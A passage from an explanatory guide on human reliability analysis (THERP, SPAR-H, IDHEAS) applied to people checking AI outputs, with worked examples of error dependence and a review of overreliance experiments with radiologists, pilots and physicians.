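A wrong AI reading fits under unreliable information. As an invented example, suppose the base probabilities are 0.05 for unreliable information, 0.02 for an unfamiliar type of lesion and zero for the third. Together they give 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. If interruptions have a weight of 3 and fatigue has a weight of 2, the second bracket is 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4. With no chance to recover, the radiologist would accept 0.069 × 4, or about 28%, of the wrong readings. Multiplying the weights, as SPAR-H does, gives 6 instead of 4 and raises the estimate to 41%, so the choice of formula alone can change it by half.

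IDHEAS-ECA separately calculates the chance that the person runs out of time. This would matter for the Patriot crew, which had about one minute, and for a radiologist with an hour left for 80 scans, or 45 seconds each. If a proper check takes longer than 45 seconds on 30% of scans, the chance of running out of time is 0.30. The overall probability is then 1 − (1 − 0.28) × (1 − 0.30), or about 0.50. The hospital could measure how long checks take, so this part of the estimate needs less guesswork than the rest.

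### Where the numbers come from

Many of the base probabilities and multipliers have weak foundations, despite looking precise. Xing and colleagues at the NRC acknowledge that many older methods were built without strong data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. According to Baweja and colleagues, the developers of SPAR-H calibrated its base rates against THERP and another older method. This calibration keeps the methods consistent with one another but doesn't test any of them against what people do.

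The evidence behind IDHEAS-ECA is broader. Xing and colleagues gathered results from nuclear plants and simulators, records of human performance in other industries, published experiments and expert judgement, and organised them into 27 tables. Twenty tables cover individual influencing factors. Others cover the lowest error rates people achieve, how factors combine, and how often people recover from mistakes. The better-supported method could still give a poor estimate for the scan reader, because an error rate for reading a faulty gauge may not apply to disagreeing with software that has been right for a year.

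The way methods combine factors also lacks firm support. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods. They had no strong views on whether to add or multiply the factors, and generally attributed their choice to historical convention. Most methods multiply, although the few papers that examine the question tend to favour adding. Almost all the interviewees also believed that factors affect one another, but most methods treat them as independent. For example, a tired radiologist may rely on the AI more than a rested one, so fatigue and a wrong "clear" from the AI could together do more harm than their separate multipliers suggest.

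Human reliability analysis has almost no data on AI advice to calibrate against. *Report 5* describes all its probabilities as illustrative because, as of April 2026, nobody had published measurements from people working with AI in nuclear operations. *Performance Shaping Factors*, another page of the same reference, proposes new factors, such as the AI's reliability and how well the operator's trust matches it, and states that their values have no empirical basis. It adds that operating experience can't supply a failure rate for AI advice as it does for equipment. That is less true of the scan reader, because the hospital can compare thousands of its readings with later diagnoses, but the hospital still lacks a figure for how the radiologist responds to those readings.

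Medicine and aviation do have experiments on how people respond to wrong automated advice, which a later section describes. A hospital could use a measured acceptance rate as the base probability and use HRA only to adjust it for conditions the test did not cover. Suppose a test on ordinary day shifts finds that radiologists accept 25% of the AI's wrong readings, and the hospital wants an estimate for stressful night shifts. SPAR-H's multiplier of 2 for high stress would give 50%. A multiplier of 10 would give an impossible 250%, because SPAR-H's developers chose its multipliers with much smaller base probabilities in mind. The correction formula would bring this down to 77%, but only another test could show whether 77% is right.

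### When AI changes the job

Skogstad and colleagues argue that AI causes difficulties that a better multiplier would not solve. They set out three challenges, based on interviews and their own experience of safety analysis.

One problem is how to include AI in the calculation. HRA methods sort tasks and conditions into set categories, and AI does not fit neatly into any of them. The analyst may also be unable to predict how a complex model will behave, or which new kinds of human error it will introduce. If the AI keeps learning, any analysis of how people interact with it soon goes out of date. Skogstad and colleagues suggest using the existing factors for the interface, complexity or training. They also suggest the teamwork factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the oil industry, if people come to treat AI more like a colleague. They accept that the multipliers would still be wrong for AI,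 and think the ideal solution within traditional HRA would be to add new task types and factors.

The scan reader is easier to analyse in one respect. If its model changes only when the maker issues an update, the hospital can repeat the analysis after each one. But the radiologist's habits can change between updates, and a new analysis would have to account for that too.

Another challenge is that AI changes what people do. An operator who used to run a process may now only supervise it. HRA can handle supervision reasonably well because control-room operators already do a lot of it, but it has difficulty when the person almost never has to intervene. As the AI improves, people may lose skill, motivation and understanding of the system, take longer to react and become less likely to take over. They may in practice stop making the decisions formally assigned to them. Skogstad and colleagues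 warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about such a person. They offer no method for measuring this gradual change, and a single error probability can't represent it.

AI can also affect reliability indirectly, through the organisation. Suppose the hospital expects the scan reader to save time and doesn't replace two radiologists who retire. Each of the others now reads more scans. The AI has made errors more likely, even on scans it reads correctly, but an analyst who looked only at the interface would miss this. Skogstad and colleagues also mention changes in training, workplace culture and the status of a profession. They suggest that analysts look for these effects during the interviews and observation that precede any calculation. That work can show the hospital that staffing matters, but someone still has to choose a multiplier.

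Skogstad and colleagues point out that past accidents are much easier to analyse, because the analyst already knows what the AI did and how things turned out. For future accidents, they suggest looking at dynamic HRA, which simulates how a situation and people's responses develop over time.

### Recent extensions

Researchers have started to adapt HRA to automated systems but have produced few numbers so far. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) considers operators who monitor fleets of driverless taxis from a control room and help when a car gets stuck. It describes the operator and the car with matching sets of performance shaping factors. The operator's attention corresponds to how the car's computer allocates processing power, and experience corresponds to the range of conditions in which engineers have tested the car. The paper also includes the number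 of cars per operator and how well the operator understands who is responsible for what.

This could help an analyst notice that the same fog obscures both the car's sensors and the operator's video feed. But Correa-Jullian and colleagues do not estimate any error probabilities. The comparison between people and cars is also limited, because a tired operator may start to accept whatever the car proposes, while a computer short of processing power will fail in some other way.

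In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri use a method called Phoenix to calculate the probability of crew errors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second of the two 737 Max crashes. Phoenix traces how a crew could fail to gather information, decide or act, and links each failure to its causes in a network of conditional probabilities. They divide the correct response to MCAS into five tasks, from holding the control column to trimming the aircraft by hand. They estimate that high stress and poor attention raise the probability of operating the column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008, and that manual trimming is the task most likely to fail.

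The results match the accident, in which the crew managed the tasks with the lowest error probabilities but could not trim the aircraft by hand. This is weak evidence for the method, because Jafarli and Al-Douri took the crew's conditions from the accident reports and already knew which tasks had gone wrong. The case is also a poor guide to overreliance on AI advice, because MCAS followed fixed rules and moved the aircraft's tail without recommending anything to the pilots. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave how an AI itself can fail to future work, so their analysis covers only the human half of the event tree.

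Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) object that THERP, SPAR-H and IDHEAS attribute errors to individuals, while real crews fail by deferring to a superior or settling on a wrong explanation together. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, they simulate a control-room crew with three language-model agents that talk to one another as an accident unfolds. Each agent has a set rank, area of knowledge and typical behaviour under stress.

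In a simulation of Three Mile Island, the agents took an average of 134.8 minutes to correct their mistaken diagnosis, close to the 138 minutes in the real accident. This match is less impressive than it looks because the simulation lasted only about 150 minutes and a separate agent secretly steered the crew back whenever its behaviour became historically implausible, including when it recovered too soon. Even with this steering, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the realism checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. Simulated crews might one day help analysts explore how a team responds to a wrong AI recommendation, but these results don't justify using them to estimate how often real people would accept one.

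Enhanced system hazard analysis, a simpler method from 2017, adds human and machine reliability to an existing risk score. The score comes from a US military scale that combines a hazard's severity and frequency, and runs from 1 (the worst) to 20. The analyst multiplies the score by the combined reliability of the person and the automation, so a less reliable pair gets a lower, and therefore worse, score. The method also lets neighbouring risk categories overlap. On the original scale, a 9 is "undesirable" and a 10 is "acceptable with review", although the two hazards may hardly differ.

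Suppose missed tumours score 10 on this scale. The hospital's AI is wrong on 4% of scans, and a radiologist working alone would misread 10% of those scans. If either can prevent the error, the standard formula for a backup gives a combined reliability of 1 − 0.04 × 0.10, or 99.6%, and the score becomes 9.96. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and accepts 25% of its errors, the reliability is 99% and the score is 9.9. The score barely changes, but the errors that get through rise from 4 to 10 per 1,000 scans. The backup formula is correct only if the radiologist is as good at spotting a tumour after seeing the AI's "clear" result as when working alone.

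## How much protection does a human check add when it depends on the AI?

Engineers add a second safeguard so that the first can fail without causing harm. If an alarm fails in 1% of fires and a sprinkler fails in 2%, both fail in 0.02%, provided the failures are independent. If they share a power supply, one power cut disables both, and 0.02% is far too low an estimate. An analyst can make the same mistake by treating a radiologist's errors as independent of the AI's when the radiologist sees the AI's answer before checking the scan.

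### When multiplying is correct

For an AI and a person looking for the same problem, this relation always holds:

probability that both miss = probability that the AI misses × probability that the person misses when the AI has missed

The two failures are independent if the last term equals the person's ordinary miss rate. A radiologist, for example, would then be just as likely to miss a tumour whether or not the AI had missed it. An analyst can multiply the two ordinary miss rates only if the failures are independent.

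A radiologist who has seen the AI's answer of "clear" is not an independent check, however skilled they are, because that answer can affect where they look, how long they look and what they make of a faint shadow. That is how the radiologist in the last example could misread 10% of the scans the AI got wrong when reading them alone, but 25% after seeing the AI's answer.

### The case for an imperfect AI

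*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that safety tests often treat an AI as if it were the only safeguard. It mainly criticises LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The benchmark's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that laboratories also have people, who catch most hazards but get tired, become absorbed in a task or grow used to bad practice.

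Suppose a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%. Radpour calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, so even an AI that fails the benchmark would cut missed hazards from 20% to 8%. The gain is larger for a tired researcher on a night shift who catches only 50%. An AI that catches 70% would cut that researcher's missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

The general point is sound, since a benchmark score for the AI alone can't establish whether a laboratory would be safer with it. Radpour also states the conditions that human and AI errors must be only weakly correlated and that people must act on the AI's warnings. Radpour considers uncritical deference to the AI the most dangerous situation. But Radpour cites no data for the claim that an AI adviser's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, and the calculations assume no correlation at all. Software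 doesn't get tired, but a tired researcher may be especially ready to assume that no warning from the AI means no danger.

Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. These studies are better evidence than the multiplication because a measured result already includes the effect of any dependence between human and AI errors. They show that people and AI can do better together in some settings, but not that their errors were independent.

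The 8% figure also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. Out of 100 hazards, the person alone would miss 20, and the AI catches 12 of those. If the person dismisses the warnings about 3 of those 12, the pair misses 11% instead of 8%. Radpour treats false alarms only as friction, but frequent false alarms could lead people to dismiss correct warnings more often.

### Recalculating with dependence

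THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of failing at a second task after the first has failed. In the table, N is the base error probability for the second task. Here it is 20%, the share of hazards that the person misses when working alone. The AI misses 40%.

| Dependence | Formula | Person's miss rate when the AI has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 8% |
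| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.24 | 9.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.314 | 12.6% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 40% |

The formulas raise the base probability by a fraction of the difference between it and 1. That fraction is a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high.

At the high and complete levels, the pair misses more than the 20% of hazards that the person would miss alone. This means that the AI has made the person worse at finding hazards, because the two finding the same hazards difficult can't explain the result by itself. If there are 100 hazards, the AI misses 40 and the person alone misses 20. Even if all 20 of the person's misses are among the AI's 40, the pair misses only 20, the same number as the person alone. For the pair to miss 24, the person must overlook at least 4 hazards that they would have caught without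 the AI. At complete dependence, they overlook at least 20 such hazards.

A result below 20% doesn't prove that the AI did no harm. The pair might miss 12.6% because some hazards are hard for both, or because the person has stopped looking carefully. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know how often people working alone miss the hazards that the AI missed. Suppose they miss 35% of those hazards when working alone and 60% when they see the AI's answer. If the person's misses were independent of the AI's, both would miss 8% of all hazards. Shared difficulty raises this to 14%, and the AI's influence on the person raises it to 24%.

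Dependence does less damage when the AI is better than the person. At complete dependence, the pair misses whatever the AI misses. For Radpour's tired researcher, that is 30% of hazards, well below the 50% they would miss alone. If the rested researcher used the same AI, the pair would miss 18% at high dependence and 30% at complete dependence. Deferring removes more protection when the researcher is rested because their own judgement is better.

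### What makes the errors go together

Some dependence arises even if the person never sees the AI's answer. For example, a faint lesion partly hidden by a rib is hard for both software and people to see, so both may miss it.

An AI and the person checking it can also miss the same problem because they rely on the same data. If a scan cuts off the bottom of a lung, neither the AI nor the radiologist can find a tumour there. The AI can also learn human mistakes. If its developers trained it on reports by radiologists who tended to overlook one type of lesion, it may overlook that type too, and radiologists with similar training are less likely to notice.

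Anchoring, by contrast, requires the person to see the AI's conclusion. They start from it and adjust too little. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes a closely related process in control rooms. Operators form an explanation of what is happening, fit new information into it and may dismiss whatever doesn't fit. If the explanation is wrong and persists, their later actions are likely to be wrong too. Similarly, a radiologist who sees the AI's "clear" result before looking at the scan can start from that explanation and mistake a tumour for an old scar.

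Dependence can also spread among several reviewers if each assumes that another has done the real check. SPAR-H has a rule that partly reflects this. When people check one another's work, the third error in a sequence gets at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high. Suppose an analyst counts the AI's miss as the first error and then adds three reviewers, each of whom would miss 20% alone. With low dependence for the first reviewer, the calculation is:

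0.4 × 0.24 × 0.314 × 0.60 = 0.018

If the checks were independent, the probability of a hazard getting past everyone would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0032, or about 3 in 1,000 hazards. Instead, about 18 in 1,000 get past everyone. The third reviewer catches only 40% of the hazards that reach them, half the rate the analyst might have expected.

Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they know and trust each other. It would not apply to a radiologist who reads the scan in another building without knowing what anyone else concluded.

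### Making the check more independent

THERP's developers illustrated the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If they add up a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up reduces it to low, but they may again misread a handwritten 3 as an 8. If they check the next day, the arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt, but they will probably still misread the same ambiguous instruction. A change of method or a delay can remove one source of dependence and leave another in place.

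Having the radiologist record a finding before the AI's answer appears prevents anchoring during the first look, but the radiologist can still abandon a correct finding when the AI disagrees. The hospital should therefore keep both the original finding and the final one, and could ask for a reason whenever they differ. Lesions that are hard for both the radiologist and the AI to detect remain hard. The main drawback is time, because the radiologist has to read every scan in full. With 45 seconds per scan, they might start recording a hurried "clear" just to see the AI's answer, which would make the first reading useless as a safeguard.

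In a **blind second review**, another radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer or the first report. This protects against anchoring and deference to a colleague. With the hospital's first model, 10 errors in 1,000 scans get past the first radiologist. If the second radiologist misreads 10% of those 10 scans, they catch 9 errors. This takes 1,000 extra readings, or about 111 for each error caught. But those 10 scans are probably harder than average, because the AI and the first radiologist both got them wrong. If the second radiologist misreads 40% of them, each error caught takes about 167 readings. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, including those in which the first report was right.

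The hospital could add a second AI from another maker, or a different kind of evidence such as a blood test. A second AI helps most if its developers used different training data, since AIs from different makers can still make the same mistakes. Adding a tool can also increase false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans and these errors are independent, at least one tool will flag 9.75% of healthy scans. A radiologist who sees two "clear" results may also look even less carefully than after one, which would cancel some of the benefit on scans that both tools got wrong.

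The hospital could save money by limiting the extra checks to scans where dependence is likely to be worst, such as those radiologists read near the end of a long shift.

### What IDHEAS-DEP covers

The US nuclear regulator has developed a newer approach to dependence. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how one human failure changes the conditions for the next. It might leave the crew with a wrong idea of the situation, use up their time or take equipment that they need. The analyst:

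1. checks whether the two tasks share a function or system, a time, people, a location or a procedure;
2. treats the failures as independent if they share none of these, or as completely dependent if a faulty procedure causes both and nobody has a chance to recover;
3. for other cases, goes through the ways in which the first failure could make the second more likely, and discards those that don't apply;
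4. gives each remaining one a low, medium or high value, and combines the values with the base error probability.

An analyst who needs a more refined estimate can instead recalculate the second error in detail with IDHEAS-ECA. The formula for the quicker version is:

error probability = 1 − (1 − base probability) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Here each d is the value for one way the first failure affects the second. It is 0.3 when the first failure creates a wrong mental model through closely linked reasoning. Applied to Radpour's example, this would make the person's miss rate after an AI miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The AI and the person would both miss 0.4 × 0.44, or 17.6%, of hazards, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

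According to NRC slides, IDHEAS-DEP doesn't use THERP's five levels, but its arithmetic is closely related. A single value of 0.05 gives the same answer as THERP's low dependence. More importantly, IDHEAS-DEP requires the analyst to name the reason for the dependence, which often suggests a remedy. For example, the analyst can rule out groupthink if someone outside the group is available to question the crew's interpretation.

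The method is limited to pairs of human failures in which one comes before the other. If the two happen together, the analyst has to assume an order. For longer sequences, the analyst splits the failures into pairs or groups the earlier ones together. An AI's wrong answer is not a human failure, so using the method for the scan reader goes beyond its stated purpose.

IDHEAS-DEP also adjusts error probabilities only upward. A relevant success between two failures can break the dependence, but the method doesn't lower the probability of error when a success makes the next task easier. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of an AI adviser, that a correct warning helps the person notice a hazard. Kichline and colleagues don't explain how to apply minimum joint probabilities, which some nuclear analysts set for combinations of human errors so that multiplication doesn't produce an implausibly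 small number.

The guidance is a research document, not a binding requirement. NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) invited public comments on it until 26 January 2026.

### Can the levels be carried over to AI?

THERP's basic logic about dependence applies well to a person checking an AI. An AI's mistake can make the person's mistake more likely, just as a colleague's can, and THERP's developers considered complete independence between a worker and a checker very unusual. An analyst who uses any of THERP's middle levels of dependence will probably make a more accurate estimate than one who assumes independence.

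The specific values are harder to defend. THERP's developers chose them to divide the range between independence and certainty into steps that gave believable results for nuclear plants, and they told analysts to use real data instead wherever it existed. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park later set out to improve the equations. But better data on successive human actions wouldn't show how people respond to software.

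The usual rules for choosing a level of dependence also fit AI badly. SPAR-H's table bases the level on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and place, and whether new cues appear between them. The AI and the radiologist are not the same crew, which suggests less dependence. But they work on the same scan at the same time, and the AI presents its conclusion directly to the radiologist who is supposed to check it.

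Whaley and Kelly describe an incident at a nuclear plant that was losing cooling water while shut down. They reason that even if the operators had not believed the water level was falling, the pumps would eventually have run badly and set off alarms. Because the alarms would have corrected this mistake, the analysts could treat the next task as independent. A wrong "clear" sets off no alarm, so the radiologist may never get such a correction.

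Analysts can also count the AI's influence twice. Whaley and Kelly warn against adding dependence for an effect that a performance shaping factor already covers. In the earlier SPAR-H calculation, rating the interface as misleading raised the radiologist's error probability to 0.50. Applying high dependence as well would raise it to 0.75, even though the AI's wrong answer was the reason for both adjustments.

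THERP also leaves out negative dependence, in which one failure makes another less likely. An AI might be good at finding the hazards that people overlook, as Radpour hopes. If the 20 hazards the person misses were all among the 60 the AI catches, and the person acted on its warnings, the pair would miss nothing. The lowest miss rate THERP can give for this case is 8%, so it can underestimate the benefit of a well-chosen AI as well as overestimate the benefit of a poor one.

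Like SPAR-H's factors, the levels don't account for the AI's track record. With a base miss rate of 10%, moderate dependence raises the miss rate to 23% and high dependence raises it to 55%. The radiologist's 25% acceptance rate with the first model is close to the moderate figure, and the 60% rate with the better model is slightly above the high one. The usual rules would still assign both cases the same level.

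The levels are more useful for checking whether dependence matters to a decision. Kichline and colleagues suggest that analysts may be able to skip the dependence analysis if setting the second error probability to 1 doesn't change the overall result. The hospital could do this by assuming that its radiologists accept every wrong reading. With the first model, that means 40 errors per 1,000 scans, compared with 4 if the radiologists were fully independent. If the hospital could tolerate 40, it wouldn't need to estimate dependence. If it could tolerate 10 but not 40, its decision depends on how radiologists behave when the AI is wrong, and it should measure that instead of choosing a level from a table.

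## How are human-AI teams tested for overreliance?

A hospital can test its radiologists for overreliance by showing them wrong AI readings and counting how many they accept. Researchers have run tests of this kind since the 1990s, first with pilots and more recently with doctors who use language models. The result depends on who takes part, which errors the researchers plant, how often the errors appear and what the participants have to lose.

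### Designing a scenario test

In a scenario test, people do realistic work with an AI while the researchers control when it is wrong. A test of the scan reader could go like this:

1. Recruit radiologists like those who will use the tool, including the trainees who cover nights.
2. Collect scans with a diagnosis that a biopsy or the patient's later history has confirmed.
3. Prepare a right and a wrong AI reading for each test scan, using the hazard analysis to decide what the wrong ones should be.
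4. Split the radiologists into three groups and rotate the scans between them, as in the table below.
5. Mix the test scans into a longer queue that the AI reads correctly, with the usual time limits and interruptions.
6. Compare the signed reports with the confirmed diagnoses, then tell the radiologists about the planted errors.

| | Scan set A | Scan set B | Scan set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Right reading | Wrong reading |
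| Group 2 | Right reading | Wrong reading | No AI |
| Group 3 | Wrong reading | No AI | Right reading |

Analysts need the scans read without AI as a baseline to separate the AI's influence from errors the radiologists would have made anyway. Every set of scans appears in every condition, so the result can't come from one condition having harder scans.

The planted errors should cover the situations that worried the analysts. The hospital might choose two from the STPA scenarios: a "clear" result on a scan with a spinal tumour, and a blank screen after the software has failed. The hospital also needs to include some false marks on healthy tissue, because radiologists may be good at rejecting these but poor at noticing what the AI missed. Real mistakes that the tool made on old scans are the best material, because invented ones may be too easy to spot, which would make the radiologists look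 more careful than they are.

Many published experiments test unrepresentative users. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and many gave them tasks outside their expertise. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. These experiments are useful for comparing designs, but the rate at which crowd workers accept AI advice on hotel reviews is little evidence of how often radiologists would accept it in their own work.

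Realistic tests are also hard to design. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. It instead tested spoken consultations in which AI suggestions arrived while the doctor was still asking questions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, gave residents written descriptions of mammograms and ultrasound findings instead of the images. Residents can't overlook a lesion that the text describes, so this kind of test measures how they interpret a finding but not whether they would notice it.

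The researchers also have to decide when to show the AI's answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants at least sometimes gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. This shows whose mind the AI changed, but recording a finding first also guards against anchoring, as the previous section explained. If the hospital's radiologists will see the AI's reading straight away, the test should show it straight away too, and the rotating groups will still provide a baseline.

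### Measuring reliance

Researchers use several measures, and some of them ignore whether the AI was right.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | Whether the AI was right |
| Switch fraction | Decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with it | Whether the change was an improvement |
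| Weight of advice | Change in the person's estimate ÷ distance from their first estimate to the AI's | Whether the person moved towards the truth |
| Right-output acceptance rate | Right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs | What the person does when the AI is wrong |
| Wrong-output acceptance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | Whether the person would have made the same error alone |

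Weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical answer towards the AI's, as a share of the initial gap between the two. If a radiologist measures a lump at 6 mm, the AI gives 10 mm and the radiologist settles on 9 mm, the weight of advice is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Moving that far is sensible if the lump is really 10 mm across and a mistake if it is 6 mm. The first three measures are more informative when analysts calculate them separately for right and wrong AI outputs.

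Suppose two radiologists each read 100 scans, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Each scan needs a yes-or-no answer.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted | 80 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong readings accepted | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 82% | 82% |
| Wrong reports | 2 | 30 |

Two radiologists both agree with the AI 82% of the time, but the second makes 15 times as many errors as the first. A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell them apart. The second accepts 82.5% of the AI's correct readings and 80% of its wrong ones, so this radiologist's decisions hardly depend on whether the AI is right.

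Two narrower measures cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases with a correct AI answer in which the person switched to it. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of cases with an incorrect AI answer in which the person kept their own correct one. Ideally, both would be 100%. These measures isolate the AI's influence, but they ignore cases where the AI's answer and the person's initial answer were both wrong, which can also harm patients.

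All these measures assume that an output is either right or wrong, or at least that it has a correct value. This is often untrue of long answers from general-purpose assistants, which the next section covers.

### Experiments with pilots and clinicians

In cockpit simulations by Mosier and colleagues (1998), pilots followed wrong automated recommendations even when other evidence contradicted them. As mentioned earlier, pilots in these simulations shut down an engine after saying that they would not. Stein reports that in related experiments, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. A hospital that wants to rely on a second reader should therefore test the pair together.

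*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest medical experiments, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

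| Readers | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a test without deliberately wrong suggestions would have missed most of the difference between them. The figures don't include ratings made without AI advice, so they don't show how many of the errors the readers would have made alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a tool fit for clinical use should be.

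Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured a baseline in a randomised trial, published in JAMA, in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Stein reports that accurate AI raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The trial therefore gives little reason to treat explanations as a safeguard, although clinicians could in principle have used them to spot the bias.

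The loss from bad advice was much larger than the gain from good advice, but good advice may be much more common. If these figures held for a tool that gave both, bad advice would have to make up 20% to 28% of the total before the tool did more harm than good on average. The hospital's first model is wrong on 4% of scans. So although the trial showed how much harm wrong advice can do, it is a poor argument for doing without AI.

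Other clinical experiments found effects in the same direction. In one that Stein cites, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers made the software's output wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to feel more confident when using the AI, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors.

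### Physicians using language models

Many trials of language models in medicine measure only whether doctors do better with the AI than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but physicians with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Results like these could reflect underreliance or overreliance. Researchers can measure overreliance directly by planting errors in the AI's advice.

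*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

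The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

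The training did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be slight or substantial. However, physicians may come to over-rely on the traffic light itself, and check even less when all the models make the same mistake and the light is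 green.

### One average, two kinds of behaviour

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to separate the good effects of an AI from the bad. They built CORA, a language-model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could change their own answers.

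Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to split the results by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

The physicians' accuracy improved overall but fell by more than 18 points on the questions that CORA got wrong. The table also separates the two sources of dependence discussed in the previous section. Working alone, the physicians were wrong on 29% of all questions but on 48% of those that CORA got wrong, because some questions were hard for both. After they saw CORA's wrong answer, the 48% rose to 66%.

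The measured rate of overreliance depends on the definition. The physicians ended up wrong on 61 of the 92 questions where CORA was wrong, and a common definition counts all 61, giving 66%. But on 44 of those, the physician had been wrong from the start. If we count only the 48 questions where the physician began with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one on 17, or 35%. The hospital needs the first figure to estimate how many patients could come to harm, and the second to judge how much of that harm the AI causes. If a report gives one percentage without its definition, the figure could be off by about a factor of two for the reader's purpose.

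Physicians were more likely to follow CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did. They also made more good corrections when they thought a citation supported CORA (76.9%, compared with 34%). However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. The physicians also had to inspect and rate every source, which few would do on a busy ward.

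### "Cognitive surrender" in the general public

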